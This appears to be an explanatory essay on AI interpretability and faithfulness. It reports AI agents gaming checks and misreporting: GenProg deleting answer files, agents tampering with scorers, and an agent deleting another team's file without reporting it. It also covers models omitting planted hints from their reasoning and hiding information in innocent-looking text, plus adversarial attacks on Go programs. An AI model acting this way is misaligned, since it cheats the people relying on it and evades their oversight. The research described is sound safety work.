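| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent also leaves out an expert that the Qwen model uses on every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons, although inneratom-ai found that 12 per cent is enough if all the neurons are ranked together.

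This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function. But explaining a single prediction in the largest Gemma model still requires accounting for about 286,000 neurons, even if each neuron's function is clear. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer, as in the circuit for verbs.

### What neurons are useful for

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output shows a single function, although the passages that activate it suggest two unrelated ones. An automatic description based on those passages did not mention John at all.

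Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods that are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks.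 Most seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, which a developer relying on the model's answers could easily miss.

### Naming the parts and predicting the whole

Several researchers thought the essay had caused too much excitement. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC, which released the AlgZoo networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

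Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can name. Hilton is talking about how much of a model's computation people can explain, and ARC does not consider even its 432-parameter network fully understood. There is no agreed unit for this kind of understanding, so Hilton's figure is best read as "almost nothing" by a demanding standard.

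People can know what every part of a system measures and still have to run it to see what it will do, as Deep Blue's builders had to. ARC wants to predict that behaviour, including failures nobody has seen. Winer describes a plan to lower a model's estimated chance of catastrophic failure through training.

Goodfire's tests fall somewhere between these aims, since its descriptions predict when a neuron will fire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still predict this on gibberish, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. These checks are sensible, because people mostly want to look inside a model to anticipate what it will do in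 untried situations.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found apparent activity in the salmon's brain. The scanner measures thousands of points, so a few will pass a statistical test by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods for explaining neural networks, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation of a method it learned must be wrong. Earlier that year, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that features from random language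 models scored about as well on the usual automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained ones.

One reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday", and a language model will label it correctly. A correct label is therefore not evidence of what the network learned in training.

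Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical hypothesis, state how uncertain it is, and test it against alternatives. The simplest control is to repeat the whole procedure on a random network. Altering the model also gives some protection, because forcing on a feature in a random network would not produce text in which it described itself as a bridge. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons with random directions. Good scores for labels are weak evidence by themselves, and this applies equally to the 90 per cent estimate and the autoencoders it is meant to replace.

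### Whether full understanding is a realistic aim

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for trying to understand what happens inside AI models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He thought AI equivalent to a country of geniuses might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable for people not to know how such systems work. If a model learned to deceive its makers, its answers would be poor evidence of its intentions, so they would need a way to check inside it. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

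Amodei cited an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise is evidence that these tools can help find a fault that somebody planted, and the auditing results of Shone and Dunlap also support this. The exercise is weaker evidence that the tools would find a fault that nobody planted or suspected.

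Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers in the field may be attempting something impossible. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They doubt that anyone could compress a model's behaviour a billionfold, and say it is only an assumption that AI reasoning follows specific processes people can understand.

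Even complete success with neurons would not remove this difficulty. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so describing each in ten words would take 33 million words, about the length of a large encyclopaedia, and would still not explain how the neurons interact. The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent would be at least 65,000 poles. Cammarata expects AI agents to run most of the experiments, and agents could also search the descriptions for those relevant to a particular question, but people would then depend on one learned system for information about another.

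Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that nobody will write a short account of everything a large model does, but their argument is weaker against partial explanations. The account of how a model adds 36 and 59 takes a few sentences and was specific enough for researchers to test.

AI researchers were pessimistic when the organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Only 20 per cent of those who answered one question thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The question defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. About 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and they answered before anyone had published an attribution graph of a commercial model. But the question was about explanations that the AI gives ordinary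 users, and Haiku's account of carrying the one would not have met that definition.

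## Tests of whether a learned method can be put into words

Researchers could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku had misdescribed how it added 36 and 59 because they had already traced the calculation. Nobody has such a trace for most of what language models write, so researchers usually test a model's explanations less directly. They add something to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, they know at least one reason for the new answer and can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

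Researchers usually check the explanation a model gives in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before its final answer. They call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

### Planted hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. In other runs the prompt suggested an answer. The team read 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

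Developers have since trained models to reason at length, which could have made their written reasoning more faithful. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The team also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a planted clue to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the clue, but in most of these tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

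A model might also change its answer by chance. To reduce this problem, *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that suggest a wrong answer, on questions that the model gets right without them. The questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by guessing. The score is

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

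If a hint changes 50 out of 200 answers and the reasoning for 20 of those 50 mentions the hint's effect, the rate is 40 per cent. The other 150 answers are excluded, so a model that rarely follows hints can still score very low.

Tests that use only misleading hints may also make models look more candid than they are. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

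In the largest of these comparisons, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint that Chen's team had used. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

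Faithfulness scores depend on who or what reads the reasoning, so higher scores for newer models may not show that they are more faithful than the two that Anthropic tested. In related work, Young applied three automatic judging methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that gave someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A gap of 50 points between two models scored in the same way probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of ten points between two studies may not.

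Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text, but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers shown to users. He suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. Keywords are weak evidence for this, because a model can mention a suggestion without attributing its answer to it, and a short final answer has less room for keywords. Still, someone who sees only the final answer will miss much of what the model wrote about the hint.

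Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a huge calculation has to omit most of it, and they found that models mentioned hints much more often when allowed to write more. Their objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but in these tests the omitted hint changed the answer, and a reader deciding whether to trust the answer would want to know about it.

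Even a perfect score on such a test would leave most of the method unexplained. If a model writes "I chose B because the professor suggested it", it discloses one cause of its answer but doesn't explain how it answers questions without such a suggestion.

### Written reasoning that does part of the work

Like a person's written reasoning, a model's chain of thought can be either the working that leads to an answer or an explanation of a decision already made. When a model multiplies two long numbers in writing, it uses the results of earlier lines in later ones, and would probably get the answer wrong without them. In other cases, the model would give the same answer whatever it wrote.

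In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude models rely on the reasoning they write out before answering. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If corrupting the reasoning didn't change the answer, the model probably hadn't relied on it. The models relied on their reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

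Later research, described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), found that models' answers depend more on their written reasoning when a problem needs more computation, and when the models are specially trained to reason. Larger models without this training tend to answer without relying on the reasoning they write. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of "Reasoning Theater", in which researchers could detect from a model's internal activity that it had settled on an answer early, although it went on writing as if it were still deciding.

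This distinction is useful to people who monitor models. In August 2025 the evaluation organisation METR gave models hints too complicated to use without written working, and the working nearly always showed that they had used them. So a long and difficult plan will probably leave a trace in the working, though a hint that a model can follow in a single step may not. This is reassuring only as long as models need to write to do difficult things, and write in ways that people can read. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed in 2023 that a model can learn to encode information in innocent-looking reasoning.

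Researchers can also test faithfulness by adjusting a model's weights so that it loses the knowledge stated in one step of its reasoning, then checking whether its answer changes. *Position* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers construct a new question by changing the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning. For example, if a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan application is the applicant's low income, they can raise the income and leave everything else the same. If the model still rejects the application, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

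Some of these tests measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that faithfulness measured by changing the text is related to faithfulness measured by changing the weights, but not symmetrically. It also warns that training a model to improve on one measure may not improve it on another.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit most of the method. If Haiku had written out its addition column by column, the digits it wrote would have affected the answer, but it would still have needed some way to get from 6 and 9 to 15. The text records intermediate results but not how the network calculates each one.

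### Reports about internal states

Some researchers ask models directly about themselves. But a model's training text contains a great deal about people and AI, so the model can give a sensible answer without any access to its own workings. A good test therefore needs a fact about the model that is not in that text.

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between pairs of flats, holidays and other things according to randomly drawn weights. For flats, ceiling height might matter a lot and distance from the shops very little. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers correlated moderately well with the real weights. Training the model to report weights accurately improved its reports, including on choices that this training had not covered.

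Samuel could have read such weights off his checkers program, but nobody can read them off GPT-4o, so this is real information about a learned system. The model might have got it indirectly, though, by predicting its own choices in a few cases and generalising, much as an outside observer would. The method was also very simple, since it only applied a few weights to features that already have names.

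Jack Lindsey, who led the work on Haiku's addition, tried a more direct test at Anthropic in October 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's internal activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

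The model often reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not just relying on its own text. But it failed about four times in five, and detecting something odd is much easier than explaining how one reached a conclusion.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he also added the activity for "bread" to the model's earlier processing, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. It apparently answered by checking its earlier activity, even when that activity had been altered.

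### People also misreport their reasons

People, like models, can give false reasons for their decisions, yet few would conclude that people are unfit to make decisions. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

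Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the cause of a judgement, so they give whatever cause seems plausible. In a related experiment, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had people read about a job applicant and say how much facts such as her good looks or a spilled cup of coffee had influenced their opinion of her. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would influence someone. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, and on most questions neither group's answers matched the real effects. Haiku's description of carrying the one looks like the same kind of mistake.

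K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people's reports are much more reliable when they say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain the causes afterwards. This is close to the distinction between reasoning a model uses and an explanation it adds later. It also suggests that Nisbett and Wilson's results should not be extended to everything people say about their thinking.

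We should not require learned systems to state their true reasons for a decision, because most doctors and drivers could not meet that requirement. A false explanation also does not prove that a model is trying to deceive anyone, since the shoppers gave false explanations without lying.

It is still unsafe to rely on a false explanation. We trust surgeons mainly because of their track record, which a new model often lacks. A shopper's mistake about stockings affects one purchase, whereas a model's mistake may be repeated for millions of users because a developer can run many copies. Developers can also ask a model the same question a thousand times from a clean start and record every artificial neuron as it answers, which psychologists could not do with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Developers therefore have less excuse than those shoppers for accepting a plausible explanation.

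### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that AlphaZero's internal activity showed many ideas that chess players have names for, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Oxford looked for ideas that people did not have. They tried to pass these on by example, as people usually do with skills they cannot put into words.

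They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Ideas that matter in such positions are likely to be ones it learned late. The team assumed that some concept explained why AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and that a list of weights v, most of them zero, could represent the concept. If z is the network's activity in a position, v has to satisfy

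v · z(preferred line) > v · z(rejected line)

at each move along the two lines. (For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality is the other way round.) A computer then finds the v with the smallest weights that meets all of these conditions.

This gave the team far too many candidate concepts, and many applied to only one position or were already familiar. To find the useful ones, the team taught them to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

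The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than on the human ones. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so only 17 or 18 in every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. The measure shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than people's, but not that no person ever had the idea.

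The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers chose at random which puzzles to use before and after the lesson. They counted an answer as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

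| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on its natural square straight away. AlphaZero first attacked with it from another square, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which would let White give up the queen for two lesser pieces several moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

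Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would make the gain very unlikely to be luck. But scores are whole numbers of puzzles, and with eight rises and two falls, the usual calculation across concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.32. On that basis the gain is less than three standard errors, so it is probably real but much less certain than the published figure implies.

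The study also had no control group of players, so the grandmasters may have improved because they learned particular concepts, or because they had seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think that players at this level already search for unusual ideas. A better design would have had other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then take the same test. The team did this with its machine students, and the ones trained on random positions also improved a little.

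Nobody explained the concepts to the grandmasters in words or even showed them labels. The researchers describe one concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board, and warn that such descriptions oversimplify. If the grandmasters learned something, they may have been unable to state it fully, just as AlphaZero could not state it. The skill would then be tacit knowledge for both, like the cyclist's balance. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood the point of individual moves, but it is much less clear that they could have said what the puzzles had in common.

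### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who uses AI to design physics experiments, thinks such partial understanding is not enough for science. He expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. He also thinks that new tools, perhaps AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. His views appear in *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, an extract from a book by Grace Huckins that MIT Technology Review published on 30 November 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the extract.

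Small-scale cases already exist. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an AI-generated design for a better gravitational-wave detector and reports that nobody knows why it works. Such a design differs from a network's weights because physicists can see every part of it and calculate what it will do. But they lack the idea that would explain why this arrangement is good and what else it might be good for.

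Krenn and Champion (2026) seem to overstate the case when they write, in a *Daedalus* essay, that a machine's solution to a problem people cannot solve "must contain new ideas and tricks". The program may simply have tried far more combinations of familiar parts than a person could, in which case there may be no idea to extract. Schut and colleagues allow for this possibility in chess, where they list raw computing power as one source of superhuman play, separate from new knowledge.

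Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, now researches how to pass on at least some of what networks learn. She borrows an idea from education research, the "zone of proximal development", which is the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The study therefore used some of the world's best players, who were the most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas. Kim accepts that people are not guaranteed to learn anything from complicated scientific networks, but she finds the attempt urgent, partly because she wants her children to have the satisfaction of understanding something deeply.

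As Newsroom America reports, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they could not fully explain to their colleagues. A grandmaster needs only to find the right move. Physicists can at least test a design before they understand it, and according to Krenn and Champion, laboratories have already carried out many of the experiments Krenn's programs proposed.

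## Cases of learned solutions nobody expected

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex was in a similar position to physicists who cannot say why an AI-designed detector works. He knew every setting in a working electronic circuit but could not fully explain it. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he produced the circuit by automated trial and error on a real chip.

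### Thompson's circuit

Thompson wanted a circuit to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used 100 simple logic cells in a corner of a chip that software can rewire. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock or other outside components. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task impossible.

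A string of 1,800 binary digits fixed all the cells' settings and connections. Thompson started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, fed the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by roughly the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from recombining high-scoring strings and altering a few digits at random. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

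Thompson then looked for the parts of the circuit that mattered. He traced every path along which a signal could reach the output and found that these paths included only about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program held cells at constant values, one at a time, and kept each change that did not harm performance. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, and some of them had no path to the output. One cell's own result was not used anywhere in the circuit, yet holding that cell constant badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

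Engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can work out what it will do. They also keep transistors fully on or fully off, so that each stands for a 1 or a 0. Thompson's score required neither, and his circuit relied on whatever the transistors physically did. This made it very compact but sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the search, but the output flickered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Loading the same digits into another part of the chip cut the score by about 7 per cent, although a different string from the final generation did almost perfectly there. Knowing all 1,800 digits was therefore not enough to know the method, because it also depended on the physical properties of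 one patch of silicon.

### High scores without the task

Thompson's search also found solutions he did not want. His measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so with the simplest version of the score, a circuit that copied its input to its output earned some points. The search got stuck on such circuits until he adjusted the score to give them zero. This is a small case of reward hacking, which is scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend.

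*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many more cases from researchers who use this kind of search. In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some that somersaulted to keep moving. A tall body moves quickly as it falls, and random changes produce one more easily than they produce working legs. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

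GenProg repairs faulty software by varying it until it passes a set of tests. The tests for one broken sorting program checked whether its output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In a different experiment, the tests compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in files. Candidates suddenly began to get perfect scores, but when the researchers examined them by hand, they found that the programs were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the tests gave every candidate a perfect score.

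OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case from reinforcement learning. The company trained an agent on the video game CoastRunners, in which players race boats round a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for making progress, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

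Points along the way are useful because an agent that gets nothing until the finish may never learn to reach it. But they can also change which strategy is best, as Google DeepMind (2020) pointed out, unless they are what theorists call potential-based. To make them so, a designer gives each position on the course a number Φ, such as one that rises towards the finish, and pays the agent for the change:

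bonus = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

A boat that sails in a circle ends where it began, so its bonuses add up to zero. (The full formula can also give less weight to later rewards.) The targets in the lagoon, however, gave a reward on every lap.

### Move 37

The most famous surprise from a learned system, and one that people admired, is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, where experienced players rarely put a stone so early. It had learned from human games to estimate how likely people were to make each move. It put the chance of a human choosing this one at 1 in 10,000, according to a statement by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis reproduced by History of Information. AlphaGo played it anyway because its objective was to win, and its search and its games against itself favoured the move. Commentators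 immediately saw that the move was odd, but nobody could be sure it was good until later in the game.

Google DeepMind credits AlphaGo's move 37, in the second game against Lee Sedol, with helping to win the game and upending centuries of traditional wisdom. One game can't show how much a single move contributed. In the fourth game Lee played a move that was also rated at 1 in 10,000, and beat AlphaGo.

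Lehman and colleagues report welcome surprises too. One team wanted a six-legged robot to be able to walk when damaged, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination of times the feet could spend on the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

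The same kind of search, which kept whatever scored best, produced both elbow-walking and falling over. People decided afterwards which result they liked. If the team had needed the robot to carry a camera on its back, they would have called elbow-walking a cheat. In Go, the designers want any win by legal moves, so they nearly always welcome an unexpected way of winning. In a boat race, points are only a proxy for what the designers want, so a system can score well in ways they would reject. A designer could prevent many such results by restricting the search to behaviour people had already thought of, but the same restriction would rule out move 37.

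### The Go programs' blind spot

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, which they called an adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the weights.

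The team's first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without any search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the trick no longer worked.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected program. This one let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounded the ring. In Go, stones come off the board when they have no empty points next to them. KataGo failed to react in time and lost the whole ring. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move.

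The adversary beats KataGo at Go but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they give each player a single number. KataGo's weakness did not show up in ordinary games because the strategy that exposes it is so bad that strong players, including KataGo itself, would not normally use it. After seeing the adversary's games, human experts could copy the strategy and consistently beat several top programs without a computer's help.

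Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first was already in use by KataGo's developer, who had begun to include hand-written positions with such rings as starting points for a small share of its training games. The resulting program reliably beat the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched a great deal. The team also ran nine rounds of training the defender against the latest attacker and then retraining the attacker. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the final defender, beat that defender in 81 per cent of games at a moderate level of search. The third approach, a Go program built on a different kind of network, also lost to rings.

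Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never reach positions that expose a mistake both sides make. Amateurs quickly learn to defend against rings. What KataGo learned about which groups are safe differs from what people learn, and millions of games against itself did not reveal the difference.

### How often AI agents cheat

One well-documented case proves that something can happen, but it doesn't show how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 that researchers had sent in because they were surprising, and nobody counted the uneventful experiments. The same problem affects reports about current AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of agents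 misbehaving. A language model labelled 6 per cent of these reports as reward hacking, but nobody can calculate how often agents reward hack without knowing how many tasks they did.

To measure how often agents cheat, researchers give them a fixed set of tasks and check every run. The security company Gray Swan did this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It tested 20 models and reported the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

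Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that three kinds of behaviour counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

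| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. Gray Swan's range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance, and it shows that developers can build capable agents that seldom cheat on tests like these. The implications for everyday use are less clear, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and nobody knows how closely they resemble the tasks people give to agents.

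Measured rates of cheating also depend on who does the audit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity puzzles, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, so the success rate without cheating was 26.1 per cent. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs and 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. Those audits covered different models and runs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but these differences probably do not fully explain why the share of successful attempts that involved cheating was about eleven times higher in the new audit.

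The US standards institute NIST reported the lowest figure, but it had warned that its numbers reflected what its tool detected and were not absolute claims about any model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) tried to avoid relying on judges by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method counts uses of the planted loopholes more reliably, though an agent may also find a loophole that nobody planted.

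Controlled experiments can also show what makes cheating more or less common. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and spelled out the consequences, cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that simple changes to make the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 87.7 per cent without reducing task success. Some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was presumably more difficult to find. The lowest rates in Gray Swan's table may therefore not hold on harder tasks.

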